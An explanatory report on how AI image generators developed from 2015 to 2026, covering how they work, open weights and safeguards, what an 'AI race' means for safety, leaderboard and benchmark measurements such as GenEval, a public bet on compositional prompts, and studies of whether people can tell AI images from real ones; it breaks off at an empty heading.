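# How fast AI image generation has improved, and what competition between developers does to safety

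## What are image generators, and what is meant by an AI race?

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt can be three words or several paragraphs, and the picture often comes back in seconds. University researchers built the first modern text-to-image model in 2015, and its pictures were blurry squares the size of a desktop icon. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its sister products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

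A dozen or more companies now compete to have the best image generator. Many people call this competition a race, a word associated with the worry that a developer in a hurry will skip precautions. This report covers how fast image quality has improved and whether competition between developers has reduced safety, both in image generation and among the companies that build the most advanced AI of every kind.

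### How a prompt becomes a picture

Developers train an image generator on a very large number of pictures, each paired with a text that describes it. The program processes these pairs in batches, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its output fits the data slightly better. The parameters come to reflect regularities in the pictures, such as what a dog looks like or where a shadow falls, without anyone writing rules for them. Large collections come mostly from the web, where pictures often have captions or descriptions beside them. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes a collection of 400 million such pairs, released openly to close the gap to the private collections used to train the leading models of the time.

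Many image generators use a method called diffusion. During training, the developer adds random noise to real pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that only static remains, and the model learns to remove it. *More Realistic Pictures From Text* describes generation as starting from pure static, with no picture underneath. The trained model removes the noise a little at a time, and the prompt steers each step so that the shapes that emerge fit the words. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI creates DALL-E, an AI that can create art from basic descriptions* (2022), OpenAI describes a process that gradually alters "a pattern of random dots" into an image. Different static leads to a different picture, so the same prompt can give a new result each time.

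A prompt leaves most of the picture open, so the model has to supply the missing details. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) gives the example of "a painting of a capybara sitting on a field at sunrise", which may need a shadow, depending on how the animal sits, though the caption mentions none. A user can check the details that the prompt does specify, and prompt adherence is how completely the image contains them. This is separate from realism, since a picture can pass for a photograph and still show four apples when the user asked for five.

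### From 2015 to the models of 2022

The 2015 model came from the University of Toronto and is described in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues, 2015). The researchers trained it on 82,783 photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, each with at least five captions. The program drew patches onto a canvas step by step and gave some words of the caption more weight than others. To test whether it was merely copying, the researchers asked for things that the training pictures did not contain. It produced something like a green school bus, although every school bus in the captions was yellow, and a recognizable attempt at "a stop sign is flying in blue skies". Its cats were indistinguishable from dogs. The raw output was so blurry that the researchers used a second network to sharpen it.

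That second network was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a type that dates from 2014 and soon dominated the field. A GAN consists of two programs that train against each other. The generator makes pictures, the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves because the other does. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, built a text-to-image model entirely on this principle. Their discriminator was also trained to reject real pictures with the wrong caption, which pushed the generator to match the text as well as to look plausible. The results were 64 by 64 pixels and were best for birds and flowers, since the main training sets held about 12,000 pictures of birds and 8,000 of flowers. Reed and colleagues called the Toronto results encouraging but "not yet realistic", and claimed only that their own were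 visually plausible in many cases.

GANs improved over the next few years, but they were hard to train reliably (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). Pictures of ordinary scenes still had distorted objects in illogical places.

Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, suspected that the problem was scale, because researchers had been using small models and small collections of pictures. They built DALL-E, which OpenAI announced on January 5, 2021. It had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 250 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet, about three thousand times as many pictures as the Toronto group had used. It built a picture much as a language model builds a sentence, choosing one small piece after another from a fixed stock of 8,192, rather than using diffusion. When people compared its pictures with those of an earlier GAN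 on the same captions, they judged DALL-E's more realistic 90% of the time. The test somewhat favored DALL-E, because a separate program had first picked its best match to each caption from 512 attempts.

OpenAI's announcement also described DALL-E's failures. One example used the prompt "a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt, and green pants," which requires the model to match each color to the right garment. DALL-E often succeeded with a few objects, but with more it confused the colors and its success rate dropped sharply. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning could also make the model fail.

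In 2022, four strong models appeared in less than five months. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on April 6. The same day, Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune, in *Move over, Photoshop*, that making and editing photorealistic images was about to get much easier. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how the new model used diffusion to produce a 64 by 64 pixel image, which two further diffusion models enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024, roughly a thousand times as many pixels as the Toronto model could fill seven years earlier. According to *DALL·E 2*, OpenAI's page on the model, evaluators preferred it to the first DALL-E 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for matching the caption. The gap suggests that realism had improved more than prompt adherence.

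Google followed in May with Imagen but did not release it to the public. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Imagen, explains that Google withheld the model because training data from the web carry harmful social associations, and a model that reproduces them would hurt people who already face discrimination. On July 12 Midjourney, a small independent company in San Francisco, released a test version of its generator to the public. Its head, David Holz, said the next month that the company was already profitable.

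Stable Diffusion was the last of the four to be released, on August 22. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, with the start-up Stability AI and several volunteer and academic groups, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. It was similar in quality to the other three, but its developers, unlike those of the other three, "released the whole thing," as Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

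### Open weights, safeguards and staged release

A model's weights are essentially its parameters. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the files for anyone to download, run and alter. Stable Diffusion's files came with the code and a license, and the model ran on most recent consumer hardware, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted on the day of its release. Students, hobbyists and small companies could build on it without asking permission. But a developer cannot recall the files. If a harmful use is discovered a month later, copies are already on private machines, and their owners can remove any filters that came with them.

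A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behavior. DALL-E 2 shows the main types. OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, so that the model was trained on few examples of what it was not supposed to draw. Filters blocked prompts and uploaded pictures that might break the rules against violent, adult or political content, and OpenAI used both software and staff to monitor for misuse. The company also took steps to prevent the model from generating photorealistic faces of real people.

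OpenAI combined these with a staged release, in which the developer gives a few users access first and widens it as problems are found and fixed. A limited number of trusted users had access to DALL-E 2 in the spring, and a wider public beta followed in July. Stability AI also gave researchers access first. But a developer can stage a release only while it controls access to the model, so publishing the weights has to be the last stage.

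### Who makes image generators now

In 2026, the developers of image generators include some of the largest technology companies and a few small specialists. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports on a comparison of leading models by thirteen production professionals for the image company Everypixel. It covers OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2, FLUX.2 from the German start-up Black Forest Labs, and Grok from xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk. Microsoft, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also make generators. Midjourney is still independent and released version 8.2 in July. Google has discontinued its Imagen series. Such lists soon go out of date. Rebules's article appeared in late September, and on November 4 OpenAI released Images 2.6, which can return a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds.

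### Three things that "race" can mean

In the everyday sense, an AI race is product competition, in which companies sell similar things and try to win customers with better quality, lower prices or faster service. This competition has no fixed end, and a company that falls behind can retake the lead within months. At first glance, image generation seems to fit this description. OpenAI had a head start in April 2022, but Midjourney and Stable Diffusion still found users that summer.

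A race for a lasting prize is different because whoever arrives first gains something the others cannot later take back. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), such a race has a clearly defined goal (there is no "GDP race", for instance), and the winner gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. The goal usually proposed is artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most or all human work) or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

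Whether that prize exists is disputed. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, which is a high bar. If AI instead spreads through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country might not gain such an advantage. Losing the race would then be much less frightening, since the other countries might eventually catch up. The case for racing depends on the prize being real, but *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions that make it real also make a race to superintelligence extremely dangerous.

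In an arms race, each state builds up its forces because it fears the other, which gives the other more to fear. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Most arms races have no agreed finish line, but a contest between the United States and China for superintelligence would be both an arms race and a race for a prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists pressure to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and the total loss of human control over AI among the dangers of such a contest.

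The different senses of "AI race" are easy to confuse, and some people have an interest in confusing them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American officials and AI companies invoke a race with China to argue for less regulation at home. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. A better image generator seems unlikely to give a country a decisive advantage, whatever the merits of this argument for the most powerful AI systems.

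Competition between developers can improve safety as well as harm it. A company that makes advertisements does not want obscene pictures in its drafts, so a developer can win its business by preventing them. Competition harms safety when a precaution would slow a developer down or lose it customers, and the harm from leaving it out falls on other people. For example, a fake nude picture harms the woman whose face it shows, who is usually not the customer, but a developer that refuses to make it may lose the user who asked for it to a competitor that will. Open weights make this problem worse, because every user who is refused can turn to a single published model without filters.

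The consequences of a delay also matter. In product competition, a month of extra testing costs about a month of sales, which a large company can afford. In a race for a lasting prize, the same month could lose a developer the prize, so even one that takes the danger seriously has a reason to cut the test short, particularly if it thinks its rivals will. In an arms race, each side would also have to trust that the other had paused. If there is pressure on safety in image generation, it probably comes from customers and release dates. The leading AI labs are a harder case, because the arguments about a decisive advantage concern the general-purpose systems they build.

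## How fast has image quality improved?

Based on votes from one public leaderboard, the best image generator of September 2026 should beat the best of 2022 in about 98 out of 100 blind comparisons. Most of the improvement came in 2023 and 2025, while progress in 2024 was slow. Other measures show a different pace, and one popular test became unreliable because it wasn't updated as the models changed.

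### How to score a picture

A common measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares a large batch of generated pictures with a large batch of real ones. A neural network called Inception, built to recognize objects in photographs, turns every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. The researcher then computes the average list for each batch, written μ, and a table of how the numbers vary together, written Σ. With 1 for the real pictures and 2 for the generated ones, the formula is:

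FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The second compares how the batches vary. Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. Lower scores are better, and two batches with the same averages and the same variation score zero.

The formula is easier to follow if each picture gets only one number. The FID is then the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real pictures average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones average 12 with a standard deviation of 1. The FID is (12 − 10)² + (1 − 3)² = 4 + 4 = 8. The first 4 comes from the generated pictures' average being too high, and the second from the generated pictures being too much alike.

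Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) point out in *GENEVAL* that FID does not measure whether images match their prompts. A model that drew beautiful dogs when asked for cats, and beautiful cats when asked for dogs, could get an excellent score.

CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The score measures how close the two directions are. A single score doesn't show what a model got wrong, and CLIPScore is weak on prompts that are hard to draw. Ghosh and colleagues tested two models from 2023, Stable Diffusion XL and IF-XL, and found CLIPScores of 36.7 and 36.5, although IF-XL was clearly better at counting and at giving each object its own color.

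GenEval checks separately for each thing a prompt asks for. If the prompt is for a green tennis racket and a black dog, an object detector (a program that finds and outlines things in pictures) looks for a racket and a dog. The test then cuts each object out of its background and uses CLIP to classify its color. For prompts about position, it compares the coordinates of the two objects. A picture passes only if it matches the prompt on every check. The model being tested generates four pictures for each of 553 prompts, and its score is the share that pass, averaged over six kinds of task. On a sample of 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

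People can also judge the pictures directly in a preference arena, a website where visitors choose between two images from unnamed models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched one with a ranking based on more than 45,000 votes. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, the company gives the same prompt to two models picked at random, and the visitor chooses the image that better reflects the prompt.

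The votes produce an Elo rating for each model, a kind of score that chess players have used for decades. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of them, rising to 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. Only the gap matters, so a rating of 1100 is meaningful only when compared with another rating.

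### The ratings from 2022 to 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed 165 models on September 29, 2026, including several from 2022. It rates old and new models on the same scale, so readers can trace the frontier, meaning the best rating among all models released by a given date.

| Released by | Best-rated model | Rating | Gain | Expected wins against the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
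| End of 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | | |
| End of 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 326 | 87% |
| End of 2024 | Imagen 3 | 915 | 41 | 56% |
| End of 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1105 | 190 | 75% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 | 1195 | 90 | 63% |

The best model of 2024 would win only 56% of contests against the best of 2023. No model in the table overtook Midjourney v6 until August 2024, and the one that did led by only 16 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points on each rating. The pace picked up again in 2025. Half of that year's gain came in April with GPT Image 1, the model behind ChatGPT's image feature. The gain of 90 points in the first nine months of 2026 is a rate of about 120 a year, slower than in 2025 but much faster than in 2024.

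The contrast between 2023 and 2024 is partly due to Midjourney v6 coming out in December 2023. If it had come out a month later, the best model of 2023 would have been OpenAI's DALL-E 3, at 776, and the gains would have been 228 points in 2023 and 139 in 2024. 2024 would still have been the slowest full year, but it would have looked less like a standstill.

The gain for 2023 may also be too large because the table has no version of Midjourney before v6, although people were already using Midjourney in the summer of 2022. If one of those early versions was better than Stable Diffusion 2.1, the frontier started higher than 548 and rose less steeply.

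These details matter less over a longer period. GPT Image 2.5 is rated 419 points above DALL-E 3, OpenAI's best image model three years earlier, which gives it an expected 92% of the votes under the formula. It is 647 points above Stable Diffusion 2.1, which gives the 98% at the start of this section. These percentages are calculated from the ratings, not counted from direct votes between each pair of models.

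Quality also improved well beyond the leading models. In September 2026, 88 models ranked above Imagen 3, the best model of 2024, though many of them were variants of one another. The best model with open weights, which anyone can download, was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1. Its rating of 1035 was about the same as the 1028 of the best model of any kind a year earlier.

The table predates OpenAI's Images 2.6, released on November 4, but it includes two versions of the model family that OpenAI presented on September 8 in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Those two versions are practically tied for first place.

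Elo ratings measure how often voters prefer one model's pictures to another's, not how much better those pictures are. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes, whether the weaker picture has a melted face or just duller light. As obvious errors become rare, voters choose more by taste, which varies from person to person. A slower rise in ratings could therefore mean that models are improving less, or that voters agree less often on which picture is better.

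### What the same quality costs

The leaderboard also lists each developer's price for 1,000 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Comparing the prices of an older model and a newer one with a similar or higher rating shows how much cheaper a given quality has become.

| Older model (rating) | Newer model (rating) | Time between releases | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (776) | FLUX.1 schnell (803) | 11 months | $40 and $3 |
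| Imagen 3 (915) | Z-Image Turbo (941) | 12 months | $40 and $5 |
| GPT Image 1 (1010) | Grok Imagine Image (1020) | 9 months | $167 and $20 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (1105) | Muse Image (1112) | 7 months | $133 and $10 |

In every pair, the newer model came out within a year of the older one and costs between an eighth and a thirteenth as much. In the last pair, GPT Image 1.5 had the highest rating of any model at the end of 2025. Seven months later, Meta released Muse Image, which voters like about equally, at less than a tenth of the price. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, from September 2026, has the same rating as GPT Image 1.5 and costs $19.50.

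These are listed prices on September 29, 2026, not launch prices. The pairs show how much a customer could save that day by switching to a newer model. They measure the fall in prices over time only if developers have not changed the prices of their older models since launch. A company may also list a price below what the pictures cost to make in order to attract customers.

The pairs are also favorable examples. Recraft V4.1 Utility Pro came out in May 2026 with a rating of 1018, about the same as GPT Image 1, but it costs more, at $210 per 1,000 images. Cheap models exist at nearly every level of quality, but customers have to look for them.

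The best image quality has become more expensive. DALL-E 3 is listed at $40 per 1,000 images, while GPT Image 2.5, now the top-rated model, is listed at about $211, roughly five times as much. Images are generated faster than they were in the spring, however, because OpenAI cut the waiting time by up to half between Images 2.0 and Images 2.5.

### Why the ratings move

In June 2026, GPT Image 2 led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* with a rating of 1339. By late September its rating had fallen to 1171, but the ratings of nearly all well-known models had also fallen, and there is no other evidence that GPT Image 2 got worse. The scale had changed between the two dates. The September table sets FLUX.2 dev's rating at 1000 and measures all other ratings relative to it.

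Only the gaps between ratings matter, so shifting every rating by the same amount would not affect comparisons between models. Some gaps stayed about the same between June and September, such as GPT Image 2's lead over GPT Image 1.5, which went from 74 points to 66. But Baidu's ERNIE Image fell from 98 points behind GPT Image 1.5 to 192 points behind, which raised GPT Image 1.5's expected share of wins against it from 64% to 75%. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 fell from third, level with GPT Image 1.5, to 28th. It was new to the leaderboard in June, and perhaps its first votes were unusually favorable.

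The yearly gains above all come from one table, so the models are measured on the same scale. A table from another month would probably give somewhat different gains, but would be unlikely to change the overall pattern, because the gains in 2023 and 2025 were so much larger than the one in 2024.

Results also differ between arenas. A rival site called Arena runs its own contests. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which reproduces Arena's rankings, lists GPT Image 1.5 in first place in February 2026, with a rating of 1,248. GPT Image 2 arrived in April and scored 1,512 within 12 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. That was 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2, the largest lead Arena had recorded.

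GPT Image 2's lead of 242 points on Arena means 80% of the votes. On Artificial Analysis, its lead over the same model was 84 points in June and 47 in September, which means 62% and then 57% of the votes. Arena's figure comes from the first hours after launch, and the two sites have different voters and prompts. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

Companies advertise the larger number. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a 79-point improvement over MAI-Image-2.5, which means the newer model would be expected to win 61% of comparisons between the two. On Artificial Analysis the improvement was 45 points, which lowers that figure to 56%.

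Voters also judge the picture as a whole, so beauty, realism and prompt adherence are combined into one number, as Ghosh and colleagues noted about human preferences in general. A voter may well prefer the more beautiful picture even if it leaves out part of the prompt. A high rating also doesn't show that people would mistake the picture for a photograph or for human art, which requires a different kind of test.

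### How GenEval stopped working

GenEval was supposed to avoid this problem by checking only whether the right things were in the picture. In 2023 the best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested, IF-XL, scored 0.61, meaning 61% of its pictures passed. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.50, and a small imitation of the first DALL-E scored 0.23. All the recent models could easily draw a single object, but no model succeeded more than 15% of the time at placing one object to the left of another or above it.

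Three years later, scores were close to 0.90. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reported 0.85 for FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a fairly small model, when it generated one image per prompt. The paper's own system, which checks each image against a list of the prompt's requirements and then edits it or starts again, brought the model's score to 0.90. Generating 32 images per prompt and keeping the one that another program rated highest brought its score to 0.96.

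Scores on GenEval, whose scale ends at 1, had little room left to rise. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that the scores were also wrong. They had eight models from 2022 to 2025 generate images from GenEval's prompts and collected more than 23,000 human judgments of the results.

Scores on the GenEval test were within about 3 points of human judgments for the oldest models, but the gap widened for later ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4 on GenEval, while people judged 93.1% of its pictures correct, a difference of 17.7 points. Researchers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points on this test, so an error that large can easily put models in the wrong order. Gemini scored below its rivals Qwen-Image and Bagel on GenEval, although people ranked it above both.

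The cause was the object detector. Its developers had trained it on COCO, a collection of photographs in which a dining table usually appears from above, with chairs or people around it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew tables like that, and the detector recognized them. When Bagel, a model from 2025, drew a good table in a different way, the detector classified it as a bench and GenEval failed the picture. The models had learned to draw things in more ways than the detector could recognize, a problem Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift.

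GenEval therefore understated progress. Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the automatic score rose by about 31 points and the human score by about 51. The automatic score also obscured how easy the test had become. Many newer generators first expand a short prompt into a longer, more detailed one. With expanded prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of the pictures correct for each of the four leading models in the study. One of those models dates from August 2024, so GenEval had probably been of little use for comparing the best models since then.

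A later check also suggests that GenEval marks some correct pictures as wrong. GenEval failed 227 of the 2,212 pictures that EPIC produced, or about 10%. Mun and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.5, review those failures, and it judged 190 of the pictures correct. In one case, the prompt asked for a blue carrot and GenEval had reported that there was no carrot. If GPT-5.5 was right, and if the pictures that passed deserved to, fewer than 2% of all the pictures were wrong. People did not check these judgments, and GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, but the human study found similar errors.

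Kamath and colleagues wrote a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that combine up to three kinds of object with numbers, colors, materials and actions. One prompt is for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Each prompt has 3 to 10 elements, and people checked every element separately.

Qwen-Image did best. It got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts, because a prompt fails if any element is wrong. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, prompts with 3 elements would succeed 62% of the time and prompts with 10 elements 20% of the time. The average over the whole test would be about 38%, near the actual 35.8%. On the longest prompts, the leading models did worse than this, with success rates close to zero.

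By this measure, image models have improved greatly since 2022 but still have far to go. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 2.5% of prompts entirely right. In less than three years, the best result rose to about 35%, 14 times as high. Harder tests have followed, including *GenOlympiad* (2026), which concentrates on prompts at the limits of what the leading models can do.

GenEval 2 also needs an automatic judge, since nobody can pay annotators for every new model. The judge is a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. It answers one question for each element, such as whether the flamingos are purple. The test combines its confidence in the answers with a geometric mean, so one clear failure lowers the whole score sharply. Confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63.

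This automatic judge was better at telling right pictures from wrong ones than the older methods Kamath and colleagues compared it with, and it held up better on generators released after it. Kamath and colleagues expect that it could drift as well. It also gives higher scores than people do. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 44.6% on whole prompts from the judge and 31.0% from people, so the judge's scores should not be compared with human ones.

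Mun and colleagues found that EPIC raised FLUX.2 Klein 9B's whole-prompt score on GenEval 2 from 34% to 71%, as measured by the automatic judge. They also asked 25 volunteers to compare pictures for 200 prompts from another, more varied collection. Counting ties as half, the volunteers preferred EPIC's pictures to the plain model's 51% of the time for quality and 54% for prompt adherence. Neither result was statistically significant. Doubling the GenEval 2 score brought at most a small advantage in human preference, at least on these more varied prompts.

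### The bet on complex prompts

Forecasts also help to judge the pace, because they show what informed people expected at the time. The best-documented one is a bet by the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2022 DALL-E 2 could draw spheres, cubes and pyramids, but it mixed up the colors and positions when asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. It was weak at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. Alexander expected this weakness to disappear with "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor thought fixing it would require something close to human-level AI.

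In June 2022 they bet $100 on it, with terms that Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out in full. There were five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the bird has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
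- a 3D picture of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The best model available on June 1, 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts produced one picture that was right in every detail. Robots could replace the people in the prompts, since some models of the time refused to draw people. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

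DALL-E 2 would have scored zero. In September 2022, Alexander tried Google's Imagen and claimed victory in a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on its pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball. Many readers objected. Surge AI, which labels data for AI developers, offered to judge the pictures and accepted only the cat. It rejected the other two because the bell was not clearly on the llama's tail and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim.

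Other forecasters were just as optimistic. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people put the chance at about 90%, but they were wrong. In January 2024 Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, reported the results for the two leading models in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. DALL-E 3 did better, with two prompts right. It put the top hat on the cat in nine pictures out of ten, but still left out the raven's key.

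Alexander may already have won the bet by December 2024. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a user of the forum LessWrong counted four successes out of five for Google's newest model. Alexander looked at a similar set of pictures from the same model and counted three, which would have been enough to win. But he could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he left the bet open.

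On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's image feature got all five prompts right, each on the first try, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had won. The scores (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5) fit the leaderboard ratings fairly well. The score rose by only one during 2024, a slow year on the leaderboard, and the jump to five came with GPT Image 1, which is rated 95 points above Imagen 3.

Alexander was right about the three years but wrong about the few months, and the skeptics were wrong about the prompts. It is less clear whether they were wrong about compositionality. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded at once with *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, which agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered anything in general. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Marcus asked the same model for five characters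 on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row.

Alexander also found that the model could not correctly draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven with a key in one picture. He attributed this to something like the limits of human working memory, and expected it to improve once models could draw a part, check the prompt and continue. EPIC's repeated checks, which came a year later, are a crude version of that process, and they doubled the score on GenEval 2.

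The evidence favors Marcus on the narrower question of whether success with five famous prompts meant general mastery. GenEval 2 combined objects and colors at random, so its prompts were new to the models. Six months after the bet ended, the best model still failed most of the time. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

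## Can people tell AI images from human art, and which do they prefer?

Researchers test whether people can tell AI images from human work by mixing the two and asking which is which. In the best-known test of art, the typical participant got 60% right. Average scores in tests with photographs have ranged from 54% to 85%, and much of that spread comes from the choice of pictures.

### The AI Art Turing Test

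In late 2024 Scott Alexander, the blogger who made the bet on complex prompts, showed his readers fifty pictures and asked whether a human or an AI had made each one. The median score among more than 11,000 participants was 60%, or 30 out of 50, according to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* Someone guessing at random would get 25 right on average and have about a one in ten chance of getting 30 or more, so a single score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. But an average of 60.6% across 11,000 people can't be luck, which means that the participants as a group could see a small difference between the human and AI pictures.

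Alexander made the test hard on purpose. The human pictures included works by Gauguin and Basquiat, and the AI pictures came mostly from people who make AI art as a hobby. He threw out submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands, and he avoided most pictures in what he called DALL-E's "house style", which readers would have recognized at once. He also avoided human works that an AI couldn't have imitated, such as those with readable text or tangled poses. He acknowledged that people usually have more clues in real life.

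Participants relied heavily on style, although Alexander had warned them not to. They tended to attribute nineteenth-century paintings to humans and digital art to AI. Most thought humans had made every Impressionist picture except the Gauguin, which was the only one a human had painted. About 60% thought that an 1827 painting by Ingres was AI-generated, perhaps because the Greek inscription on its temple looks like gibberish if read as English.

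Some people did much better. Professional artists who hated AI art averaged 68%, and five participants got 49 of the 50 pictures right.

### Why results with photographs vary so much

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a Microsoft online game called Real or Not. In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people made 287,000 judgments, and 62% were right. Two thirds of the pictures were AI images, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. It is fairer to score the two kinds of picture separately. Players recognized 63% of the AI images and, working back from the overall score, about 59% of the real photographs. Guessing would average 50% across the two.

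Roca and colleagues tried to include both easy and hard images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 difficult ones, and the AI images among them were made with Midjourney. Its 165 participants averaged 54% correct.

At the other extreme, participants in Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) averaged 85.2% accuracy. The study, which ran from August 2025 to January 2026, used 70 real photographs and two AI versions of each, one from ChatGPT and one from Google's Imagen 3. Each of the 1,664 adults judged 20 portraits, after four practice rounds with the answers. Faces are probably easier to judge than other subjects, since Microsoft's players also did best with people and worst with landscapes. But Pavão describes his own test images as relatively simple portraits, so subject matter can't explain the 31-point gap between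 the two studies.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* that the portrait task was unusually narrow and clean, and that people may be learning what AI pictures look like. Accuracy also depended on age, falling from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties.

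Tests vary so much that comparing an old average with a new one is a poor way to measure the trend. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), participants recognized about 67% of real photographs and 56% of AI images. Microsoft's players got similar results a year later with newer generators, but that doesn't show that the generators hadn't improved.

Comparing old and new models within one analysis is more informative. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, found that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Accuracy figures from 2023 or 2024 therefore probably overstate what people can do now. Roca and colleagues, whose game used DALL-E 3 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken, said the same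 about their own result. Even the 2026 portrait study used generators from July 2025, and its participants found portraits from ChatGPT, the higher-rated of the two generators, harder to classify.

People can get better at spotting AI images with training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a 30-minute lesson in 2024 made American intelligence analysts better at distinguishing real images from AI ones. Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) trained people to recognize AI faces, in some cases with "near-perfect accuracy", according to Yildirim's *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (2026). Such lessons may need updating as generators stop producing the flaws that the lessons teach people to spot. Without training, many people overestimate their ability to spot AI faces, according to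 ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026).

People also mistake real photographs for AI images. The three images that Microsoft's players got wrong most often were all photographs from the US national archives. Only 12.6% of players recognized the hardest one as real. It shows American troops in Afghanistan in strange light, beside a helicopter whose blades seem frozen. As AI images become more realistic, people may doubt real photographs like this one more often.

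AI models now do better than people at telling AI portraits from real photographs. Kim and colleagues gave the same test to 19 models that can read images, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits, but it also labeled 23% of the real photographs as AI.

### Blind choices and labels

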